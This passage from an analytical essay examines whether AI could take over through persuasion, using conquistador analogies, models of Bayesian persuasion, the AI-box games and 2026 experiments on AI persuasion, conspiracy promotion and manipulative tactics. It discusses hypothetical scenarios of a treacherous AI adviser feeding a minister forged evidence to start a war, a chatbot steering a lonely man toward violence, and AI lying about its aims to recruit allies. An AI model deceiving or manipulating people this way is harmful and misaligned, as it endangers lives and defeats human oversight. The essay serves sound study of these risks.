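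Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He got an audience with the Aztec emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him. When the city rebelled, Cortés fought his way out and organised an uprising among peoples who resented Aztec rule. For the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

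Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and captured him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and training in how to use it, would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They knew which promises they could get away with breaking and how to talk their way out of hopeless military positions. He attributes this to experience, since the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century and Pizarro could copy Cortés. If so, an AI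 would need only a similar lead over its rivals, which is far less than the power to persuade anyone of anything. He suggests imagining a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

The most obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault, and the Inca empire was suffering from both a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After critics pressed the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading what he calls three giant history books, but didn't give his reasons in the note withdrawing it. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is Afonso, whose success involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso's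 is the only case without an epidemic, and it is also the least ambitious, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

Local rivalries fit the argument better than disease does, because exploiting them was a large part of what the conquerors did. It also took little persuasion. The Tlaxcalans, who became Cortés's main allies, had been thinking about rebelling before he sheltered in their city. He had to convince them that he could help them win, and his record in battle was good evidence of that. He deceived them about what would happen to them afterwards. An AI that looked for people with an existing grudge or ambition could likewise lie only about its own aims, without trying to change theirs.

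Kokotajlo may also have chosen his cases because they were successes. He replies that three huge successes from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that few comparable attempts failed. He also says that he hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and then found it. This is better than picking three favourites, but someone who looks for a success will tend to find one. His essay also includes failures. A Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's came to arrest Cortés and lost, and an Inca rebellion wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

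*Precedents for the unprecedented* has a more serious version of the selection problem. It adds the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company, among others, and nearly all of them won. A list of successful takeovers shows that takeovers happen, but not how often attempts succeed. Estimating that would also require counting the failed expeditions and plots, including the forgotten ones.

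All three conquerors were also armed. Cortés could bargain because he could fight, and an AI with no weapons or money would be negotiating from a weaker position. The scale differs too. These were brutal conquests, but disease rather than talk killed most of the people who died in the Americas.

### The four questions applied

| Comparison | Is there a shared channel? | Does the stronger party understand the weaker? | Can the weaker party notice and resist? | Who made whom? |
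|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and ants | Mostly taste and scent | Narrowly, but enough to set bait | Yes, if the harm is slow | Neither made the other |
| Adults and small children | Speech, within the child's vocabulary | Well, having been children | Poorly at three, better each year | The stronger made and raised the weaker |
| Humans and cats or emus | Food, touch and tone of voice for cats, very little for emus | Partly | Yes, by refusing, scratching or scattering | Neither, although people have bred cats |
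| Strong and weak chess players | The board | Well enough to exploit mistakes | They see every move but often miss the plan | Neither made the other |
| Conquerors and empires | Speech, through interpreters | Little at first, but they learned fast | Yes, but often too late | Neither made the other |
| A far more capable AI and humans | Text, speech and images | Probably well, from human writing | Yes, if somebody notices in time | The weaker made the stronger |

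The conquerors did far more damage than cat owners do, though they were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their advantages were speech, a fast-growing knowledge of local politics, and victims who realised too late what was happening. An AI adviser could have all three. But as with the ants, the weaker party in these cases did not build the stronger one or get to test it first.

### A difference of degree or of kind

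Each side in this debate has a view about how an AI would differ from us. Our experience of clever humans is a fair guide to what an AI could do if it would only be quicker and better informed, but that experience may be useless if it would differ from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees.

The chimpanzee comparison is a favourite of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI. Humans are like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and the future of chimpanzees now depends on humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that this is only one example. Chimpanzees are smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the leopards and are sometimes killed by them. The essay's writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others. The essay concludes that humans must differ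 in kind from all other animals, and that it is an open question whether a superintelligence would differ from us in a similar way.

Several people who replied to the essay think culture is what separates humans from chimpanzees. Humans learn from one another so reliably that knowledge builds up over generations, whereas most of what a chimpanzee works out is lost when it dies. One reply cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's evidence that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of memory and reaction time. Another quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from an increase in innate intelligence. A third disputes that the change came so late, because early humans already depended on cooking and other skills they had to learn from each other.

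An AI might gain a large advantage over humans just by accumulating knowledge faster. It could do so even if culture is what separates humans from other species and no similar divide can open again, because humans already accumulate knowledge. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI system could copy itself in minutes, and each copy would start with everything the original had learned. A medieval lord was at a serious disadvantage against the first person to attack him with gunpowder, even though they had the same kind of brain.

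Whether an AI differs from humans in kind or only in degree may matter less for persuasion than it seems to. Cortés did not differ in kind from the people he conquered. An AI that learned from millions of conversations would have far more experience than any human persuader, even if a person could understand all its tricks. A difference in kind would matter more if the AI had to do something no human has ever done, such as talk a contented stranger into murder. These comparisons give little reason to expect that it could.

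Comparisons can refute sweeping claims, but they can't give the probability that an AI would succeed. The example of the cat refutes the claim that a cleverer party can always get its way by persuasion, and the fall of the Aztec empire refutes the claim that a large society is safe from a few hundred newcomers. In a reader exchange at The Argument, an online magazine, one participant says that some gaps in intelligence make a big difference while others just as large do not, so anyone who fears superintelligence needs a specific argument about how it would relate to humans. Another answers that, other things being equal, smarter people do tend to get their way more often. Both can be right, because someone can get their way more often without being able to talk people into a catastrophe.

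## Is there an upper limit to persuasion?

Bryan Caplan claims that no ten words could make him kill himself. In a March 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he also said that even an infinite intelligence could not convince him to do it in the next ten seconds. He described the time needed as a function of the persuader's intelligence, but he thinks it would never fall to ten seconds, and perhaps no amount of time would be enough. His wider doubts about AI led him to make a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Caplan (2017) published. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030.

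Caplan is almost certainly right about the ten seconds, but the lonely man's chatbot and the defence minister's adviser have far longer. The adviser would also start the sort of war that Caplan worried about in the same interview. He said that nuclear war seemed far more worrying than hostile AI, partly because escalation can lead to a result that none of the main people involved would have wanted.

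### What people mean by superhuman persuasion

The essay on levels of persuasive power that quotes Caplan describes five of them.

1. Subhuman: the AI is less persuasive than a friend or a reasonably good salesman.
2. Ordinary human: it matches the best car salesman at the local dealership, or a relative who really wants something.
3. Charismatic leader: it matches the most persuasive people in history, and can get someone to devote their life to a cause they would never have chosen.
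4. Hypnotic: its effects are much stronger than any human's, though not unlimited. It might be a charismatic leader to millions of people at once, with a message fitted to each, or it might use methods that nobody understands.
5. Total control: it can make people do anything their bodies are capable of, so that a burst of noise could make someone pick up an axe and start swinging.

The essay's writer would be surprised by persuasion stronger than that of the charismatic leader with millions of personal messages, and very surprised by total control. Caplan denies that something close to total control is possible. Most people who take superhuman persuasion seriously mean something weaker, and complain that critics treat it as the power to persuade anyone of anything. Others stretch the term to cover blackmail, bribery and drugs. Believers and sceptics can therefore argue for a long time without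 disagreeing about any particular level of persuasion.

The scale also mixes up how strongly an AI affects one person and how many people it affects. An AI that was a charismatic leader to millions might be no better than a gifted human at persuading any one of them.

The chatbot has to be something like a charismatic leader to the lonely man, while the minister's adviser can be an ordinary trusted colleague. Neither needs total control over the person it persuades, so an argument that total control is impossible doesn't rule out either case.

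### A ceiling on skill

The AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that persuasion probably has a fairly low skill ceiling. In chess and mathematics a tiny group of people can outperform everybody else, and medicine and law have moderately high ceilings. He thinks very high ceilings are rare and mostly occur in fields with clear rules, an objective score and little noise. Politics has none of these, and people resist when they notice that someone hostile is trying to persuade them.

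His main evidence is that politics has few repeat winners. Chess champions beat strong opponents repeatedly, but famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and he knows of no good example of someone doing it repeatedly in different political settings. This suggests that these politicians were the right people at the right time. Selling takes some skill, but he thinks that beyond a fairly low standard, the best predictors of success are finding the right customers and making many attempts. He adds that even the best political forecasters outperform other people only over limited periods.

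The shortage of repeat winners is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone gets the chance. A prime minister who loses office can't start again as an unknown in another country, and few people live long enough for three such careers. According to Robert Caro's biography, Lyndon Johnson came close, gaining control of student politics at his college, then a club for congressional aides, and later the US Senate.

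The point about sales may even count against the sceptics. If success depends on finding the right audience and trying often, an AI that can hold a million conversations at once doesn't need unusual skill. This would help it recruit attackers but not mislead the defence minister, because there is only one and she may not listen again after a failed attempt.

How persuasive an AI can become also depends on what it can practise. A company could train a model to increase purchases or donations because it can count them, but it can't run a thousand trials of starting a war. However, an AI adviser gets daily practice at being believed, which is the only skill with people that the minister's adviser needs.

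A better reply is that an AI could imitate a different persuader for each person. No human persuader works on everyone, and most people who meet a particular cult leader are unmoved, but perhaps almost everyone would fall for somebody. Whether this would work depends on how far the persuaders' audiences overlap. Suppose twenty persuaders can each win over 5 per cent of the population. If they all appeal to different people, an AI that could imitate all twenty could win over everyone. If their successes are independent, it could win over about 64 per cent. If they all appeal to the same gullible people, it would still win over only 5 per cent. Some people seem far more vulnerable than others to cults and swindlers, so the AI would probably fall well short of winning over everyone. It would also have to work out which approach suited each person before putting them off with the wrong one.

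### Hypnosis, brains and the weather

Hypnosis is the obvious place to look for evidence of the fourth level, but it offers little. By most accounts, hypnotists can't make people do things like harming themselves or others. Hypnosis works only on suggestible people in a setting where they are ready for it, and they may just be going along with the hypnotist. The essay on levels of persuasion compares this with selling cars. A salesman can sell a car to someone who wants one, but selling one to someone who doesn't is close to impossible.

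Believers answer that people do sometimes kill or join criminal gangs, and that somebody must have persuaded them. An AI that analysed far more conversations than any hypnotist might discover how this happens and make it happen more reliably. But this is a guess about principles nobody has found. Many people who did such things also had a grievance or friends urging them on.

Another argument for a low limit is that text and speech are too narrow a channel for precise control. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Someone who saw only the screens would not know which attack to use. An AI that sees only what a person types is in a similar position, because it can make an offer or an argument but can't see what is going on in the person's brain.

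Researchers have achieved finer control than this, but only with much better access. They have triggered seizures in rats by inserting light-sensitive proteins into the brain and then shining light directly on it to activate particular neurons. They can also make an AI model misidentify a picture by altering it so slightly that a person sees nothing odd. This is easiest when they have the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody has anything like that for a human brain.

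The best reply is that the AI doesn't have to learn everything about a person in one conversation. Many people have put years of opinions and quarrels online, and regular users of a chatbot tell it much more. The essay on levels argues that this probably wouldn't help much, because advertisers and religions already adapt their messages to different groups, and dividing people into more than about a hundred types may add little. That may be right for selling shampoo, but it seems less likely for the lonely man, because the most useful thing his chatbot knows about him is that he blames a particular hospital for his mother's death.

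Sceptics also doubt that anyone could predict human behaviour well enough to control it. They compare it with the weather, which is chaotic, meaning that small measurement errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, a detailed forecast is worse than a guess based on past years. More intelligence helps little with a system like this. If errors double every day, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody has settled whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable.

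A persuader doesn't need to predict far ahead, though, if it can keep adjusting. A skilled pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. Likewise, a chatbot can adapt to each reply. Its influence becomes less certain once the conversation stops, because the man might talk to a neighbour or lose his nerve on the way to the hospital. So unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that one remark in spring could cause a murder in autumn, but it offers little reassurance about an adviser who talks to the minister every day.

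### How people check what they hear

The argument about whether people are gullible is much older than AI. *Persuasion*, a review of the evidence by Della Vigna and Gentzkow, traces the pessimistic side to the journalist Walter Lippmann in 1922 and others who thought the powerful could easily manipulate citizens and consumers. More optimistic writers, such as the economist George Stigler, thought even self-interested messages carry useful information.

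The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, so they must have ways to filter what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is likely to know and means them well. Mercier denies that exhausting or distracting people makes them believe whatever they are told. He thinks they fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their existing views.

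He also argues that many people who profess a wild belief hardly act on it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a child-abuse ring was operating from a pizzeria in Washington. Large numbers of Americans said they believed it. One man went there with a rifle, and some others left the restaurant bad reviews online. If they had believed the rumour the way they would believe that their own street was on fire, far more of them would have acted.

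Mercier's theory explains why Caplan can be so confident. A suggestion that he kill himself conflicts with nearly everything he wants, and ten words are too few to give him a reason. Some experimental evidence also supports Mercier. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people can convince others that one thing causes another, cites work by Ambuehl and Thysen showing that subjects are remarkably good at discarding explanations that don't fit the data.

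The minister's adviser can pass all of Mercier's checks. An attack by a hostile neighbour is not absurd, and the satellite pictures are a reason to believe in it. The adviser has been right for two years and has no obvious motive to lie. The minister is using sensible rules, but a source that has been honest so far can satisfy them and then lie. Swindlers gain trust in the same way when they pay out on the first few investments.

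The minister would have a better chance of spotting the forged satellite pictures if she had more than minutes to examine them. Making something that does a job is usually much easier than making something nobody can tell from the original. Toy money works well in a board game, but good counterfeit money is very hard to produce, because an examiner can always look for one more flaw. Forged satellite pictures probably have flaws too, and an analyst with a week might find them.

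Mercier's checks apply mainly to claims, but a persuader can also target what people want. Most people's preferences are not fully consistent. The textbook example is someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. A trader could keep charging this person a penny for each swap without ever lying. Real inconsistencies are usually less tidy. The minister wants never to start a needless war and never to be caught unprepared, and which matters more to her tonight may depend on which she has just been thinking about. Caplan himself described this weakness in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that one of his favourite findings in psychology is the focusing illusion, the tendency to overrate the importance of whatever is on one's mind.

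Exploiting inconsistent preferences works best when a person is already torn. It could change which of two holidays somebody books, and it might determine what a frightened minister does when both choices look terrible. It is much less useful to an AI when the person finds one option unthinkable, as Caplan does suicide.

### The most a rational listener will concede

Persuasion has an exact upper limit for a listener who updates her beliefs as probability theory requires and knows that the persuader is trying to influence her. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a persuader could gain from such a listener and found that it was a surprising amount.

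In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the results honestly.

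The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if he discovers the whole truth in every case. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that he has deliberately made imprecise. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty and 700 are innocent. He designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 300 guilty defendants and for 300 of the innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge knows that the defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 600 people, though she knows that only 300 of them are guilty. The results prove that the other 400 are innocent, but the prosecutor loses no convictions, because the judge would have acquitted them without any evidence.

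He can't do better than 600, because a rational listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to leave her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced.

Let *p* be the probability she starts with, and *t* the probability at which she will act, where *p* is lower than *t*. Let *q* be the chance that the persuader gets her to *t* or above. Those occasions contribute at least *q* × *t* to her average belief, and the average has to equal *p*. So *q* × *t* can't be more than *p*, and therefore:

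*q* ≤ *p*/*t*

For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. Suppose the minister thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of an imminent attack on an ordinary night, and would urge a first strike only if she were 99 per cent sure of one. The limit is then 0.001/0.99, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance of talking her into a mistaken strike is even lower, at most about one in 100,000 on any given night, because the attack would be real at least 99 per cent of the times she acted.

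Her belief that an attack is unlikely protects her more than her need to be sure. If the judge also had to be 99 per cent sure, the limit would fall only from 60 per cent to about 30 per cent. Robertson studied a judge who dreads convicting an innocent person and found that the prosecutor can still gain, however strong the dread is, as long as he does not underestimate it. If he designs his evidence to make her 50 per cent sure but she needs to be 60 per cent sure, she won't convict.

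The limit applies only to changes in belief. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader can't pay the listener, threaten her or change what she cares about. The lonely man's chatbot tries to change what he cares about, so the formula is of little use in his case.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can lie still can't beat the limit, as long as the listener is rational and understands the situation. If she knows that he will say whatever suits him, she learns nothing from his words and ignores them. A prosecutor who has to report his results honestly can do better than the liar, because the judge has a reason to listen.

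A liar can beat the limit if the listener is wrong about how the liar chooses what to say. Suppose the minister believes her adviser would always warn her of a real attack and would give a false warning only one night in 100,000. When a warning comes, she calculates that the chance of a real attack is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001), or just over 99 per cent, and she urges the strike. Her arithmetic is correct, but the adviser has decided to lie tonight, so its chance of persuading her is 100 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

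If she thought there was even one chance in a hundred that the adviser would send a false warning tonight, the same warning would leave her only about 9 per cent sure that it was true. She could avoid this disaster without being cleverer than the adviser if she had a realistic idea of how often such a system might betray her, but that is hard to get from one that has never done so.

Researchers have begun to use this kind of model to study AI systems. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested language models as persuaders, with other language models as listeners. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), one language model plays a prosecutor and another plays the judge. The prosecutor tries to get as many convictions as possible, and the judge is instructed to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A person who is tired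 or flattered may behave quite differently from that judge.

### Persuading without new evidence

A persuader may not need to supply any evidence, true or false. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, consider someone who only offers an interpretation of facts the listener already has. They assume listeners prefer whichever interpretation explains the facts better. This limits the persuader, because the interpretations that fit best tend to change people's beliefs least. But a listener who has heard the true explanation can still be badly misled if it happens to fit the facts poorly, since a false one may fit better.

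The persuader doesn't even have to know which facts the listener will see. Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows how someone can prepare interpretations for whatever happens. In one example, a politician wants a voter to accept him as the legitimate president regardless of the reported result. He might say beforehand that a win would prove how popular he is and that a loss would prove the count was rigged.

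Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several listeners does better if he can send each one a separate private message. A politician giving a speech has to use the same words for everyone, so he is often vague. If he could spend fifteen minutes alone with each voter, he could agree with all of them. No politician has the time, but a chatbot already talks to people one at a time. That gives it an advantage over most human persuaders even if it is no better at choosing words, though the advantage would shrink if its listeners told each other what it had said.

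### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing the boxed-AI role-playing game by text against people who were sure they could keep a superhuman AI locked up. The player guarding the AI is called the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky wrote in the published rules that the game should reflect the very strong claim that a mind beyond the human level could take over a human mind through text alone.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The players talk for two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI in that time. A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily, not because of a trick. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and the gatekeeper may not ignore the conversation. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

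Yudkowsky won the first two games. His opponent in the second, by his account in *Shut up and do the impossible*, couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get out, and bet $20 on it beforehand. People then offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found uninteresting.

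The games do show that people can be wrong about what would persuade them. Some gatekeepers who lost had been as confident as Caplan is, although they stood to lose only a small bet and he was talking about losing his life.

Little else follows from these games. There have been few of them, the players were volunteers interested in the subject, and most of the conversations are secret, so outsiders can't tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a human and that nothing would escape if they gave in. A gatekeeper who took the role-play seriously might decide that releasing the AI was right in the story but still refuse to release a real one. Prisons are a more realistic test, and prisoners rarely talk their way out, even though they have years to try and far more to gain than the players did.

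The experiment also leaves out advantages that each side could have in real life. A real AI could have years instead of two hours, could trick its guard, and might be far cleverer than Yudkowsky. A real guard who heard a convincing argument for letting the AI out could agree that it sounded plausible and still wait to ask colleagues about it the next day.

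## What experiments with today's AI systems show

Researchers can test whether a conversation with an AI changes someone's opinion, gets them to sign something or give money, or leaves them believing something false, but they could not run an experiment to test whether an AI can talk people into mass killing. Four sets of experiments published in 2026 tested such smaller effects on more than 35,000 people in total. They are good evidence about the first of the five steps, ability, and much weaker evidence about the third, action.

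### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with about six messages from each side. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. They report the difference in percentage points, each equal to one point on the scale.

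The researchers looked for skilled human opponents. They started with 132 ordinary people from an online recruitment site. Then they ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, practised on real people and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later the researchers added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

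The AI systems, which came from several companies, beat all of them.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (percentage points) | The AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead of four or five points made a visible difference to people who had started out opposed to the statement. After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI's lead held on all ten issues. It was a little smaller among people who already knew a lot about the subject, which is mildly encouraging, since a target such as a defence minister would probably know the subject well.

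A few people might be much more persuasive than average, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders. None did better than the average AI conversation. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, four points less than the AI. The study made a fairly serious attempt to find the best human persuaders, but it included no presidents or cult leaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better.

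Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance.

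### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with 294. The researchers therefore made the AI match them in some conversations by waiting about 92 seconds and then sending about 55 words. In those conversations, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

Slowing the AI down also reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more checkable claims nearly always changed people's views more. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. Listeners also noticed the loss of information, rating the slowed AI's arguments nearly 12 points weaker but feeling only about 7 points less understood. Charm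 does not seem to explain the gap between humans and AI, because human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The speed and length limits also affected things other than the number of claims, since a persuader with 55 words has less room to answer an objection.

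These results show no sign of the hypnotic persuasion that Caplan finds so implausible. When the AI was held to the same speed and length as some of the world's best debaters, it was about as persuasive as they were. That fits the idea that persuasion has a low skill ceiling and that the AI's advantage comes from quantity. The advantage still matters, because a real AI has no reason to write at human speed. How much it matters depends on whether the listener responds to facts. The lonely man already has plenty of facts about the hospital, so more may not sway him. The minister's adviser works with facts all day, but on the night of the false warning she would have little time to read 300-word messages.

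### From opinions to signatures and money

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the last of the four experiments measured how much money they would donate. Either an AI or one of 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

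An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), used real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person discussed a cause, such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, with an AI instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are as large as those of many face-to-face campaigns, or larger.

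The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the AI increased the number of clicks by about two.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the set that changed opinions the most produced the fewest signatures. It told the AI to supply facts and evidence about the issue, an approach that had worked very well in arguments about policy, and it added 16.2 percentage points to the share of people who signed. The instructions that produced the most signatures added 23.7 points. They let the AI mix all the methods, such as getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, or to imagine regretting that they hadn't. Hackenburg and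 colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing, either across the eight sets of instructions or across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment. With so few comparisons, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a shift in opinion as a measure of what someone will do.

The two effects also showed up in different people. Opinions moved most among those who had not initially supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. An AI trying to get a contented stranger to do something terrible would have to convert them first, and these conversations were not especially good at getting new converts to sign. The lonely man, however, already had his grievance when he opened the chatbot, and the AI was best at getting sympathetic people to act. But moving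 from agreeing with a petition to signing it is a much smaller step than moving from hating a hospital to going there with a knife.

### Arguing for what is false

The deceived minister also raises the question of whether an AI persuades less well when what it says isn't true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. The first of their four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be chance. The ordinary version, with safeguards, argued for conspiracies just as readily and about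 as persuasively.

One participant was initially 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99 per cent sure.

People were bad at noticing that something was wrong. They thought the AI had better arguments and was less adversarial when it was promoting a conspiracy than when it was debunking one, and their trust in AI rose more. In the contest over British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt that it had lied or made things up.

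The truth had some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common in the right direction, with 16 per cent of people moving by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory and 7 per cent when it argued for it. When a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, belief in the theory fell to about six points below where it had started, and the participant who had been 99 per cent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 per cent. But these corrections came immediately, from a source to which the first AI was already known to have lied about the theory, whereas the minister would have to suspect her adviser before she looked for a correction.

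Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. This cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy to about 4.6 points, partly because the model gave up arguing for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations and often argued against it. Debunking remained roughly as effective as before. When the model did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and a fact-checker checking each claim would find little to object to. The essay on the misled politician predicts this kind of selective advice from a treacherous AI.

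How well a model resisted instructions to mislead depended on its developer. In the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. So developers can make a model that is reluctant to mislead. This helps against a malicious user who has only the public version, but it gives no protection against a misaligned AI, which might ignore an instruction to be truthful.

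In the same experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking the theory greatly changed what they were willing to post, but promoting it had little effect, even with the three models that had clearly raised belief. The posts were only an exercise, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. Even so, the result supports Mercier's view that people can hold a wild belief without doing much about it.

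### Manipulative tactics

All these experiments measured persuasion as a whole, honest or not. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate out manipulation in nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that argued one side of a case. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into a risky fund. For half of this group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises, and making people doubt their own perceptions. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

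The researchers then used another language model to count the tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy and at getting them to agree to sign a petition. In the investment studies, the manipulative instructions did make more people firmer in a view they already leaned towards, and in the health studies they got more people to switch sides. On most of the other measures, the two versions did about equally well.

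Part of the explanation may be that some tactics put people off. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or made them distrust their surroundings. If a model uses all of these tactics freely, their effects may roughly cancel out. But these are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model might start appealing to guilt because the person is already refusing.

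The result may also reflect what the researchers counted as a tactic. Their list of eight did not include leaving out half of the evidence, yet every participant got a one-sided case, including those who only read the cards. The study therefore shows that adding guilt and fear to a one-sided case often makes little difference, but not how much the one-sidedness itself influenced people. That second question matters more for the minister's adviser, because an adviser that tried to make her feel guilty would probably lose her trust, whereas one that quietly omitted a reassuring report might not.

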